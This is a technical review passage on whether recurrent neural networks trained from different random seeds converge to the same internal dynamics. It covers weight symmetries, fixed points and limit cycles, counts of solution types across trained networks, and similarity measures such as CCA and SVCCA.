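# Comparing the internal dynamics of recurrent networks trained from different random seeds

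## Recurrent networks, random seeds and what "the same solution" can mean

A recurrent neural network carries information forward in time in a vector called the hidden state, which lists the activity of each of the network's units. At each step, the network combines the current input with the previous hidden state to produce a new one. Neuroscientists train such networks on laboratory tasks and use them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the connections until the outputs are right, but it doesn't directly constrain how the network produces them. Two networks that began from different random numbers may therefore produce the same outputs through different internal processes. Finding out whether they do is difficult, partly because two solutions can be "the same" in several senses.

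### The network and its seed

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, define a recurrent network by its update rule,

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),

where h_t is the hidden state at step t, x_t is the input at that step, and F is a nonlinear function whose details depend on training. The output is a linear readout, y_t = W_y h_t, which means a weighted sum of the units' activities. The same F applies at every step, so everything the network does over time comes from repeating one function.

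In the simplest kind, the vanilla network, the rule is

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b).

The matrix W_h holds the connections among the units, W_x holds those from the input, b is a constant offset for each unit, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes each entry to between −1 and 1. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network adds gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of its old activity each unit keeps and are recomputed at each step. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network carries a second vector, the cell state, and has separate gates for erasing it, writing to it and reading from it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural computation, explains that gates help because the training signal in a vanilla network tends to vanish or explode as it passes back over many steps, whereas gate values near one let it through almost unchanged.

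Training works by gradient descent, usually with backpropagation through time. This method treats the network's repeated steps as layers of a deep network, measures the error at the output, calculates how that error would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The starting weights are random. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set-up, in which the standard network has 128 units and each initial weight is drawn uniformly between −1/√128 and 1/√128, or about ±0.09. The seed is the number that fixes these draws and the random order of the training data.

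Huang and colleagues train 50 networks from different random starts on each task. They stop each one shortly after its error falls below a threshold set for that task. This keeps the final errors comparable, so differences between networks do not simply reflect one having learned the task better.

### Why weights do not settle the matter

The units in a recurrent network are numbered arbitrarily, so subtracting one trained network's weight matrix from another's can give a large difference even when the two networks behave identically. For example, swapping units 3 and 7, together with all their connections, changes the matrices but not the behaviour.

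Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Because tanh acts on each entry separately, tanh(Pz) = P tanh(z). A network with recurrent matrix P W_h Pᵀ, input matrix P W_x, offsets Pb and readout W_y Pᵀ therefore has the same hidden states as the original, with their entries reordered, and gives identical outputs for every input. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's activity, its offset and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. A tanh network with n units thus has 2ⁿ × n! equivalent versions, which is 8 for two units and roughly 10²⁵⁴ for 128.

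Arbitrary rotations are not on this list, because a rotation mixes units before the squashing function acts on them, which changes the function the network computes. In a purely linear network, any invertible change of coordinates would leave the outputs unchanged.

Albertini and Sontag proved a converse in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. If two networks without offsets start from a hidden state of zero, use an odd squashing function such as tanh, and give identical outputs for every possible input sequence, then their weights are identical up to renumbering and sign flips. The theorem excludes some special cases, such as networks in which two units have the same input weights up to sign, but randomly drawn weights almost never fall into them. Their *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* extended the result to arbitrary starting states, provided the network is observable,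 meaning that for any two different starting states, some input produces different outputs. A unit with no path to the output breaks this condition because its starting activity never affects the output.

The theorem requires exact agreement on all inputs, but training produces only approximate agreement on a narrow set of them, so matching outputs on a task does not guarantee matching weights. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) shows how much the weights can change without affecting the task. Dräger studied a 72-unit tanh network that receives a sequence of eight symbols and then replays it with no further input. He rewrote the recurrent matrix in coordinates that sort part of its couplings into groups, then deleted the groups separately. Deleting one group left replay accuracy at 1.00, while deleting another cut it to about 0.64, where chance is 0.5. These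 results are for one network and its task inputs, and the deletions that were harmless differed in other networks. Still, they show that raw weight distance is a poor guide to task performance, since a large change to the matrix can do less harm than a small one.

Huang and colleagues account for renumbering by taking the smallest distance between two recurrent matrices over all reorderings of the units. They do not also minimize over sign flips, so two tanh networks that differ only in the signs of some units would still count as different.

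### Landmarks of a dynamical system

Instead of comparing weights, one can compare how each network's update rule changes its hidden state. The hidden state is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the rule moves that point at each step. A few landmarks in this space summarise much of the motion.

A fixed point is a hidden state that the network's update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. It is stable if nearby states move towards it, and a saddle if they approach it along some directions and move away along others. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) illustrate this with a system of two variables, u and v, where u changes at the rate (1 − u²)v and v at the rate u/2 − v. Both rates are zero at three points: (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). The first two are stable, like hollows in the ground with a ridge between them, and the third is a saddle, like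 the lowest point on the ridge. A ball rolling along the ridge comes down to that point, and the slightest push then sends it into one hollow or the other. In a trained network, a saddle can lie between two stored memories in the same way.

The Jacobian makes the picture exact. It is the matrix of derivatives of the update rule with respect to the hidden state, and near a fixed point p it gives

h_t − p ≈ J (h_{t-1} − p).

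Its eigenvalues are the factors by which small deviations along particular directions multiply at each step. A deviation shrinks if the factor's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, and complex factors add rotation. In systems written in terms of rates of change, such as the one with u and v, a deviation shrinks if the eigenvalue's real part is negative and grows if it is positive. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so deviations grow along one direction and shrink along the other. At each of the two stable points, both eigenvalues are −1.

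Fixed points sometimes form a continuous line. If states pushed off the line return to it, but states pushed along it stay where they land, it is called a line attractor, and position along it can store a quantity. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* that this suits a system that adds up evidence, because the running total must stay the same between one piece of evidence and the next, whatever its value. A limit cycle is a closed loop that attracts nearby states, which then travel round it indefinitely. The picture of hollows and ridges does not fit a limit cycle, because a ball that only rolls downhill cannot return to where it started.

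The state of a real network rarely stops changing completely, so researchers also look for slow points, which are states that the update rule changes very little. The cutoff is a matter of choice. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* counts a point as slow if half the squared speed of the hidden state is below 0.01, and as fixed if it is below 0.0001. Maheswaranathan and colleagues include very slow points under "fixed points". Sussillo and Barak argue that a linear approximation is still useful at a slow point if the remaining drift is negligible on the time scale of the task. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the speed thresholds are subjective and that even at a true fixed point, a linear approximation cannot describe a region that contains several separate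 fixed points or a cycle.

### When two rules are the same rule

Mathematicians have a precise notion of sameness for dynamics, topological conjugacy. Let f be the update rule of one network and g that of another, with the input held constant in both. The rules are conjugate if there is a continuous, invertible map h, with a continuous inverse, such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x.

By convention, h is the map that translates states of the first network into states of the second. The equation means that taking a step in the first network and then translating gives the same state as translating first and then taking a step in the second network. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) treats this as the formal version of "same computation", since the two systems then follow the same trajectories with their states labelled differently.

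Conjugacy preserves fixed points, their stability, and cycles. For example, if f leaves x unchanged, then g leaves h(x) unchanged. Conjugacy need not preserve distances, shapes or rates. The rule that halves a number at each step is conjugate to the rule that quarters it, with h squaring each number and keeping its sign, because halving and then squaring gives the same result as squaring and then quartering. Both rules carry every number towards zero, but quartering does so twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. A researcher who cares about how quickly a memory fades will therefore want a stricter standard than conjugacy.

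*Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023) points out that conjugacy is an equivalence relation. If network A is conjugate to B and B to C, then A is conjugate to C, so in principle a population of trained networks divides into separate classes. In practice, when networks receive changing inputs, a single map between their states must work for all of those inputs. Networks of different sizes, such as 64 and 128 units, also have full state spaces of different dimensions, so no continuous, invertible map exists between those spaces. A comparison across sizes therefore has to focus on the smaller region where activity settles.

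### Four levels of agreement

Two networks can agree in their outputs, weights, representational geometry or dynamics. Representational geometry is the arrangement in state space of the hidden states that a given set of inputs evokes, including which states lie close together and whether they form a shape such as a ring or the corners of a cube.

If two networks have the same weights up to renumbering units and flipping their signs, they also have the same dynamics, geometry and outputs. The renumbering and sign flips define a conjugacy between the networks, and they rotate or reflect the cloud of hidden states without changing its shape. Few of the other implications between these kinds of agreement hold. Conjugate dynamics do not guarantee similar geometry, since the map between the hidden states may bend and stretch them, or equal outputs, unless the readouts also correspond.

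Networks can also have the same geometry but different dynamics. For example, the hidden states of two networks might travel round the same circle at the same speed. If both states are nudged off the circle, the first spirals back because the circle is a limit cycle, while the second keeps circling at its new distance from the centre. Recordings from undisturbed trials would be identical, but noise would slowly ruin the second network's rhythm and not the first's.

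Two networks that produce the same outputs on the training inputs need not agree at any of the other three levels, but by Albertini and Sontag's theorem, networks that produce the same outputs on every input must agree in nearly everything. The extrapolation test is intermediate, and runs a network on inputs or durations outside its training range. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) count two solutions as different if they differ qualitatively either in neural activity on the training inputs or in behaviour on extrapolation trials. They chose these criteria because an experimenter could in principle apply them to an animal, and they urge others to state their own criteria openly, since the same pair of networks may count as the same at one level and different at another.

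### Five tasks

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of small tasks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues use three. In the 3-bit flip-flop, three input channels are silent except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel. The network therefore needs 2³ = 8 distinct memories. In sine-wave generation, the input is a constant, and the output must be a sine wave whose frequency depends on it. In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that marks one of them as relevant, and it must output the running sum of the cued stream.

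For the remaining two tasks, this section uses the versions from Turner and colleagues. Delayed discrimination presents two pulses with amplitudes between 2 and 10, separated by a delay of 5 to 24 time steps. The network must remember the first amplitude through a delay of unpredictable length and then indicate which pulse was larger. Interval reproduction, also known as Ready-Set-Go, presents a Ready pulse and then a Set pulse 20 to 50 steps later. The network must measure this interval and produce a Go pulse when the same interval has passed after Set. Details such as the range of delays or frequencies vary from study to study.

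### What hangs on the answer

Researchers often reverse-engineer a single trained network, locate its fixed points, and propose the mechanism they find as an explanation of how the task is done. Neuroscientists also propose it as a hypothesis about the brain. Huang and colleagues note that this practice implicitly assumes that networks trained on the same task converge to similar solutions whatever their starting weights. If that assumption is wrong, the mechanism may be specific to the seed. The assumption does fail in some cases. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same objective had different internal structures depending on their initialisation.

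Al Mubasher and Awad make the strong claim that networks trained on the same task reach dynamically equivalent solutions even though their weights differ widely, but Turner and colleagues argue against assuming that such a universal solution exists.

The answer also affects how much we can learn from a resemblance between a network and a brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reason that if a feature of the dynamics appears in every network that solves a task, we should expect it in a brain that solves the task too, so finding it there reveals little about the brain's particular wiring. A match is more informative when the feature varies with the network's architecture, because it can rule out alternative architectures.

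Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a train of sounds, depending on context. The rats all performed well, but the neural computations behind their choices differed substantially. Ordinary gradient training produced networks in only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with the data, so a mechanism that appears under every seed may still not be the one a particular rat uses.

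## One task, several solutions: from two neurons to timing and memory tasks

Turner and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that networks with equal outputs can have different internal dynamics. They began with a problem small enough to solve by hand, then studied a nonlinear network of two units, and then trained hundreds of larger networks on tasks borrowed from neuroscience.

### A case to solve by hand

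Take two units with no input and no squashing function. The hidden state x is a pair of numbers, and the update rule multiplies it by a 2×2 matrix of weights:

x_{t+1} = W x_t.

The state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) two steps later. The task doesn't constrain the state at step 1 or after step 2.

Two steps multiply the state by W twice, so the matrix A = W² has to carry (1, 0) to (0, 1). This fixes the first column of A and leaves the two entries of the second column free. One suitable A is the 90-degree rotation, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Two 45-degree rotations make a 90-degree one, so the 45-degree rotation, with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), is a solution W. −W is also a solution, because (−W)(−W) = W². It is a rotation by 225 degrees, and doing it twice gives 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90.

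| Step | State under W | State under −W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The two networks have the same state at every even step and exactly opposite states at every odd one, because (−W)^t = (−1)^t W^t. Someone who recorded only the even steps would think they were the same system. In eight steps, W carries a state once round the origin, while −W carries it round five times (or three times backwards, since only the steps count). No continuous relabelling of the plane turns one of these motions into the other, so the networks are not conjugate.

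W also cannot change gradually into −W while still solving the task. The task requires the lower-left entry of W², which is W₂₁(W₁₁ + W₂₂), to equal 1, so W₁₁ + W₂₂ cannot be zero in any solution. That sum is about 1.41 for W and −1.41 for −W, so it must pass through zero on any continuous path between them.

Turner and colleagues work out the number of solutions from the eigenvalues of A. When the eigenvalues are complex, as for the rotation, there are two solutions. When they are real, positive and different, there are four, because each eigenvalue's square root can take either sign. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (1, 3) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Its four square roots put the state at (0.59, 0.41), (−0.59, −0.41), (3.41, −2.41) or (−3.41, 2.41) at step 1, and all four bring it to (0, 1) at step 2. When A has a negative eigenvalue, no real W exists.

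If the task were only to find A, every point on a plane of possible matrices would work. Because the network must reach A by applying the same weights twice, part of that plane is ruled out, and each remaining point corresponds to several separate solutions. When Turner and colleagues ran gradient descent from random weights between −3 and 3, different starting weights led to different branches of solutions.

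### Two nonlinear units

The next network also has two units, but its activity changes continuously and passes through a squashing function:

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x).

Each unit's activity decays on its own, and each unit receives a weighted sum of both units' squashed activities. The state again starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time T = 10. Training adjusts only the four entries of W. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 such networks, drawing each starting weight uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5.

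The trained networks reach the target in qualitatively different ways. One has a stable fixed point near (0, 1), so the state arrives there and stays. Another has a limit cycle that passes close to the target, and its state is passing that point at time 10. In a third, the activity grows temporarily, passes through the target at time 10 and then decays to zero. The error depends only on the state at time 10, so training does not favor any of these solutions over the others.

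Because each network has only four weights, it can be treated as a point in a four-dimensional space, and the solutions can be mapped. Turner and colleagues plotted the plane that passes through their three examples. It accounts for 94% of the variance among all the solutions, against 95% for the best-fitting plane, so little is lost by looking at it alone. Some solutions form a continuous manifold, a connected region of low error where the weights can change gradually while the network goes on solving the task. Others sit on islands, surrounded by higher error. Gradient descent reduces the error step by step from the starting weights, so those weights largely determine which region a network ends up in.

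Networks in the same valley can have different dynamics. Close to the origin, tanh(x) is nearly equal to x, so the rule is approximately dx/dt = (W − I)x, where I is the identity matrix. The origin is stable if both eigenvalues of W have real parts below 1. When a gradual change of weights pushes an eigenvalue's real part above 1, the origin becomes unstable and the state settles elsewhere, for instance at a new fixed point or on a limit cycle. This qualitative change is called a bifurcation. One of the boundaries where it happens runs across the continuous valley, so two networks can be joined by an unbroken path of good solutions and still have different attractors.

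The available solutions also depend on the network's activation function, not just the task. With ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, no network converged to a limit cycle. Some had fixed points away from the origin, some used a transient, and some had states that grew without limit after reaching the target.

### Contrasting pairs in larger networks

A harder task could allow more solutions, because there are more ways to do it, or fewer, because it constrains the network more. To find out, Turner and colleagues trained vanilla networks on delayed discrimination, interval reproduction and interval discrimination. In interval discrimination, the network waits 10 to 30 steps for a pulse, then another 10 to 30 steps for a second pulse, and must indicate which wait was longer. They trained 400 networks per task, each with 20, 30, 40 or 50 units, and stopped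 training once the mean squared error on the training trials fell to 0.0001.

Projecting the hidden states onto the two directions in which activity varied most reveals different solutions, as in two networks trained on interval reproduction. Both have to time two periods, from Ready to Set and from Set to Go. One network uses a separate region of state space for each period. Its state moves along a nearly circular path after Ready, and the Set pulse shifts it to the other region. The other network's state follows the same path in both periods. Ready starts a countdown towards the Go output, and Set moves the state to a different point in that countdown, so that the rest of the path takes the required time.

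In delayed discrimination, one network holds each amplitude of the first pulse at its own approximate fixed point, so its activity nearly stops changing during the delay. Another network gives each amplitude its own limit cycle. Because the delay is unpredictable, the second pulse arrives when this network is at an arbitrary point on the cycle, yet the network still makes the comparison correctly. Networks also differ in interval discrimination, where one times both intervals along a single path and another uses separate paths and oscillates.

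These pairs had identical training settings, so their differences come from the random initialization. A paper based on a single delayed-discrimination network would report that memory relies on either fixed points or oscillations, depending on which network it studied.

### Testing beyond the training range

All the networks give nearly the same outputs on the training trials, by design. To distinguish them by their behaviour, Turner and colleagues tested them on longer intervals, longer delays and larger amplitudes than those used in training.

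The two interval-reproduction networks behave differently when Set arrives much later than in training, where it comes at most 50 steps after Ready. The network with a single countdown reaches the end and produces Go before Set has arrived. This error follows directly from the way the network keeps time. The network with the nearly circular path has a limit cycle, which continues unless Set interrupts it. The tests also showed that a Set pulse arriving after Go can trigger a second output, which was not visible in the projected activity.

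In delayed discrimination, the output of the network that stores amplitudes on limit cycles does not visibly oscillate within the training range. At larger amplitudes and longer delays, the output oscillates too, so whether the network classifies the first pulse as larger depends on the length of the delay. The interval-discrimination networks also extrapolate in very different ways, but the link between the shape of their activity and their errors is harder to see.

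The result of an extrapolation test depends on which challenge is used. Two networks may agree on longer delays and differ only on larger amplitudes, so agreement on a few challenges cannot prove that their dynamics match.

### Turning the dynamics into a graph

To count the kinds of solution among 400 networks, which pairwise comparisons cannot do, Turner and colleagues reduce each network's dynamics to a small directed graph. Each node represents a region of state space in which the network gives the same output and has the same past and future responses to inputs. Each arrow represents either the network running without input or the arrival of a particular input.

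The construction starts from a chosen initial state and lets the network run with no input. The algorithm then injects the task's pulses at suitable points along this trajectory. From each new state, it runs the network until the state either repeats in a cycle or almost stops moving, and adds the resulting trajectory to the graph as a branch. Many branches soon run together, so the algorithm looks for places to merge them. It scores the separation between a state h on one branch and a state k on another as

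2‖h − k‖ / (q(h) + q(k)),

where q is the distance that a state moves in its next step. The score thus measures the gap in units of the network's own speed. Two states that are 0.02 apart and each move 0.1 per step score 0.2, a fifth of a step. If the score stays below a threshold for a run of successive pairs, the algorithm treats the branches as one from there on. A branch that contains a cycle can merge only with another that does.

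The merged graph is still large because it has a node for every recorded state. Local rules, each covering at most four nodes, then remove whatever doesn't contribute to the logic of the network's responses. A limit cycle remains as a node with an input-free arrow back to itself. In the single-countdown network, Set also produces an arrow from a node to itself, because it moves the state along a path the network is already using.

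The finished graph does not record how many steps separate two nodes, so for interval reproduction it cannot show that the network copies the interval correctly. It is also a looser standard of sameness than conjugacy, and the user can adjust it. A lower merging threshold generally keeps finer distinctions, and different rules would keep different information, so the number of solution types depends partly on the method. Still, the method applies the same criteria to every network, and it works on tasks where most of the computation happens while the state is moving, which a list of fixed points would describe poorly.

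### How many types there are

With this method, four graphs cover 93% of the 400 vanilla networks trained on interval reproduction. The table gives the corresponding figures for the other sets and shows how well activity during ordinary trials predicts a network's type.

| Task and architecture | Most common types | Share of 400 networks | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction, vanilla | 4 | 93% | above chance |
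| Interval discrimination, vanilla | 4 | 88% | 0.45 |
| Delayed discrimination, vanilla | 8 | 69% | 0.46 |
| Interval reproduction, GRU | 5 | 87% | 0.61 |
| Interval reproduction, LSTM | 5 | 87% | 0.52 |

Random starts thus lead to a handful of recurring solutions rather than 400 unrelated ones. Solutions to delayed discrimination look much more varied, partly because of the method. The task has more kinds of input, since the pulses differ in amplitude, and the algorithm compresses the task's graphs less. The vanilla sets also mix four network sizes, so the percentages do not isolate the effect of the seed.

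To build the graphs, Turner and colleagues ran each network for far longer than a trial, which neuroscientists cannot do with an animal's brain. They therefore tested whether activity within the training range is enough to predict a network's type. For each network they measured features such as how sharply its path through state space curves, how fast the state is moving at the end of a waiting period, and how similar the paths are in two parts of the trial. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the type from these features using 90% of the networks. They then tested it on the remaining 10% and repeated the procedure 50 times with different splits.

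Turner and colleagues report the accuracy as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.46 is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Activity on ordinary trials therefore contains some of the information about a network's type, but far from all of it. In interval discrimination, for instance, the classifier distinguishes networks with limit cycles from those without. In interval reproduction, it mixes up the two most common vanilla types because they behave alike during the training intervals and differ only after the Go pulse.

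The mix of solution types depends on the architecture. Some types appear in vanilla, GRU and LSTM networks, while others appear only in particular architectures. The most common type among the GRU networks never occurred among the 400 vanilla ones, so a researcher who trained only vanilla networks would probably never have found it, however many seeds they used. Architecture is one of several choices that affect the spread of solutions. Huang and colleagues set out to measure and control that spread across 3,400 networks.

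### A task where the networks agree

Some tasks do not divide networks into types. Turner and colleagues also trained vanilla networks of 25, 30 or 35 units on context-dependent integration, and all of the networks formed an approximate line attractor. This agrees with Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found a shared fixed-point structure for the same task in 2019.

The networks did not behave identically, though. Turner and colleagues fed them five input sequences whose numbers added up to zero, so any nonzero final output was an error. The errors varied widely, even among networks with very low training error, but these were differences of degree rather than kind. The errors correlated only weakly with properties of the linearised dynamics, such as how well the network retained its recent inputs, so no single property separated the accurate networks from the rest. Longer training lowered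 the training error in sudden steps and made the networks behave more alike on the five sequences, but considerable variation remained.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that whether a task produces one mechanism or several depends on when it requires an output. The tasks in the 2019 study require an informative output at every moment, whereas delayed discrimination and the interval tasks require one only at the end of the trial, which leaves the network free until then. The conjecture fits the two-unit examples, where the only condition applies to a single moment, but nobody had yet tested it by changing only the required output.

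### Slow points or limit cycles

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues later came close to such a test in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025). They trained about 80,000 networks on short-term memory tasks and varied what the networks had to do after answering.

Their simplest task is delayed activation. The network starts in a given state and must output 0 during a delay, then 1 for a short response period. They used networks of 100 units whose recurrent matrix had rank 2, so two variables are enough to describe the recurrent computation, and the whole flow of the system can be drawn on a plane.

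With a delay of 75 milliseconds and a response of 10, the outcome depended on the learning rate. At a rate of 1, the network failed to learn. At 0.01, it developed a limit cycle whose slow rotation carried the state across the decision boundary at the right time. At 0.0001, it formed a region of slow points through which the state moved slowly until the response was due. In both successful networks, the units became active one after another during the trial, so recordings that stopped at the end of the trial would look much the same. After the trial, the network with the limit cycle kept repeating the sequence, whereas the other settled into constant activity.

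A single network can also switch from one mechanism to the other during training. Kurtkaya and colleagues followed one case in which a line of slow points formed, then curved, and was finally replaced by a limit cycle. The mechanism a researcher finds may therefore depend on when training stops.

Two toy models explain why the learning rate and the delay should matter. For slow points, the model is

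dx/dt = x² + r,

with x starting at 0 and the output switching on when x becomes very large. If r is a small positive number, x lingers near 0 before it shoots upwards, and the time this takes is π/(2√r). A delay of 100 time units therefore needs r to be about 0.00025. For limit cycles, the model is x(t) = sin(2πrt), with the output on while x is negative. Half a turn takes 1/(2r), so the same delay needs r = 0.005.

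Training fails when an update makes r so small that the output would switch on only after the trial has ended. The error is then constant, so its gradient is zero and further updates no longer change r. In the slow-point model, with a response period as long as the delay T, the distance from the correct r to this zero-gradient region shrinks as 1/T², while the slope of the error near the correct r grows as T². The largest usable learning rate therefore falls as 1/T⁴, or as 1/T⁵ when the response is much shorter than the delay. For limit cycles, the exponent is between 2 and 3. Doubling the delay thus cuts the largest usable rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points but only 4 to 8 for limit cycles, so limit cycles should become the more common solution as delays grow.

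Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained networks without the rank restriction to report, after the delay, which of two possible cues they had received. They sorted the trained networks automatically by the share of activity at low frequencies, which is small when oscillations are sustained. The measured exponents were 4.05 for slow points and 2.72 for limit cycles, both within the predicted ranges. Both mechanisms occurred at short delays and low learning rates. Only limit cycles occurred at longer delays or higher rates, and learning failed when these were increased further. The seed therefore influences which mechanism a network learns only at short delays and low learning rates, and the training conditions determine it elsewhere.

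The small change to the end of the trial had a surprisingly large effect. When the rank-2 networks had to return their output to 0 for 30 milliseconds after responding, most of them developed limit cycles. A comparison of 1,600 networks, 100 per condition, confirmed the shift. In the unrestricted networks, a post-response period of 50 milliseconds eliminated the slow-point solutions. This is probably because a limit cycle carries the state back across the decision boundary by itself, while a state that has moved slowly past the slow points and settled needs something else to bring it back.

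This supports part of Turner and colleagues' conjecture, since a stricter demand on the output removed one of the mechanisms. It also makes it risky to draw conclusions about animals. Many experiments reward the animal as soon as it responds and have no equivalent of the post-response period, and networks trained with and without that period may use different mechanisms. Kurtkaya and colleagues add that connections in the brain can reorganise within a trial, so there may be no settled rule to observe afterwards, and the two mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart in practice.

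### Holding a memory or passing it along

Networks can also store a memory without slow points or limit cycles. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a linear network that receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. As in Turner and colleagues' two-unit task, the output matters only at one moment.

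One solution keeps the value in a single direction of state space, where the recurrent connections almost exactly cancel the natural decay, so the activity hardly changes during or after the delay. Another solution connects many directions in a chain. The memory starts out small, grows as it passes from one direction to the next, and reaches the direction that drives the output at time τ. Total activity can be very low in this solution because the network is nearly silent until the output is due.

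Here the difference comes from the objective, not the seed. Qian and Pehlevan obtained the persistent solution by penalising large weights and the chain-like one by penalising activity. Ordinary gradient descent from small starting weights arrives close to the persistent solution, so we would not expect another seed with small starting weights to produce a chain. Noise, like extrapolation, reveals the difference between the solutions. The networks with the lowest activity were also the most sensitive to random disturbances, because the connections that amplify the memory also amplify the noise.

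### Switching rhythms

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, by contrast, the seed alone determines which mechanism a network uses. The paper's 20 networks, of 100 units each, were all trained in the same way from different seeds. A brief pulse sets which of four rhythms a network should produce: theta (from 4 Hz), alpha (from 8 Hz), beta (from 14 Hz) or gamma (30 to 50 Hz). The output is the unweighted average of all the units' activity, and training optimizes only the share of the output's power that falls in the requested band.

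When the command changes from alpha to beta, the alpha rhythm has to vanish from the output. In 7 of the networks, it vanishes because the individual units largely stop oscillating at alpha frequencies. In the other 13, the units keep oscillating at alpha frequencies, but their timing changes so that the peaks of some coincide with the troughs of others, and the rhythm cancels out in the average. In one of these 13, the units' alpha oscillations were on average almost twice as large in the beta state as in the alpha state, yet the output contained almost no alpha rhythm.

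The researchers separated the two groups by the fraction of its alpha amplitude that the average unit kept after the switch, with a cutoff at 0.1. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the values form two distinct clusters, so its exact position has little effect on the grouping. Both kinds of solution are possible because the training objective depends only on the average across units, not on how individual units produce it.

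The switch from beta to gamma can work in yet another way. In one network the researchers examined, mostly the same units carry both rhythms, but the mean activity shifts across the whole network, which moves the state from near one unstable fixed point to near another. At the beta fixed point, the Jacobian has a pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude 1.008, so small deviations grow by 0.8% per step while rotating at 27.7 Hz. At the gamma fixed point, the frequency is 34.4 Hz. When the researchers started the network from its mean activity in each state and let it run without input, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz respectively, so the linear approximation gives roughly the right frequencies.

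Other features appear with every seed, or nearly every seed. The pattern of activity across units in the theta rhythm is largely unrelated to the patterns in the other three rhythms. Units with short time constants, which respond quickly, dominate the fast rhythms. To test their role, the researchers held selected units at their average activity so they could no longer oscillate. Holding the fastest 10% of units this way removed nearly all the beta and gamma power in the typical network, while holding the slowest 10% left 79% of the beta power and 96% of the gamma power.

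Beta and gamma share units to different degrees in different networks, with the correlation between the two patterns of activity ranging from 0.46 to 0.92 across the 20 seeds. Networks that learned shorter time constants tend to have lower correlations, though the evidence for this link is weak (rank correlation 0.45, p = 0.048). This may be because they have enough fast units for each rhythm to use a separate group.

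## Comparing the geometry of hidden states: CCA, SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance

Plotting hidden states, as Turner and colleagues did, can show how two networks differ. But a plot shows only two or three directions of activity, and nobody can inspect one for every pair among hundreds of networks. Researchers therefore often use a single number to measure how similar the arrangements of two networks' hidden states are. Several such measures are in use, and they can give very different values for the same pair because they ignore different features of the arrangement.

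### From two networks to two matrices

All the measures start from the hidden states of both networks, recorded at every time step on the same trials. The first network's states form the rows of a matrix X, with one column per unit, and the second network's states form the rows of a matrix Y. For example, if the networks have 128 and 64 units and each runs on 100 trials of 30 steps, X is 3,000 × 128 and Y is 3,000 × 64.

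Each row must hold the same time step of the same trial in both matrices, but the columns don't have to match because the numbering of units is arbitrary. The researcher then centres the matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that constant offsets in activity don't affect the score.

For a matrix A, ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ‖A‖∗ is the sum of its singular values, which are the factors by which A stretches space along perpendicular directions.

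### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second network's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the rows. It then finds the next most correlated pair, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network, and continues until the smaller network has no directions left. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show that the correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of

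Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2).

Here Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the two networks' activity, and Σ_XY holds the covariances between one network's units and the other's. The outer factors whiten the activity, rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. Each ρ lies between 0 and 1. The usual score is their mean, but the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists the mean of their squares as another standard choice, so two papers that report "CCA similarity" may be using different measures.

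CCA's whitening gives a direction in which the network's state barely moves as much weight as the direction in which it moves most. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, address this with singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which keeps only the largest principal components of each network, the perpendicular directions with the most variance, and then applies CCA to them. They keep enough components to account for 99% of the variance. For recurrent networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues give about 95% as typical, and they use one minus the mean correlation as a distance.

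Raghu and colleagues illustrate SVCCA with two small feedforward networks trained on the same task from different random initializations. The most active units in the two networks respond quite differently across the data. After SVCCA, the leading pairs of directions look almost identical, apart from some reversed signs.

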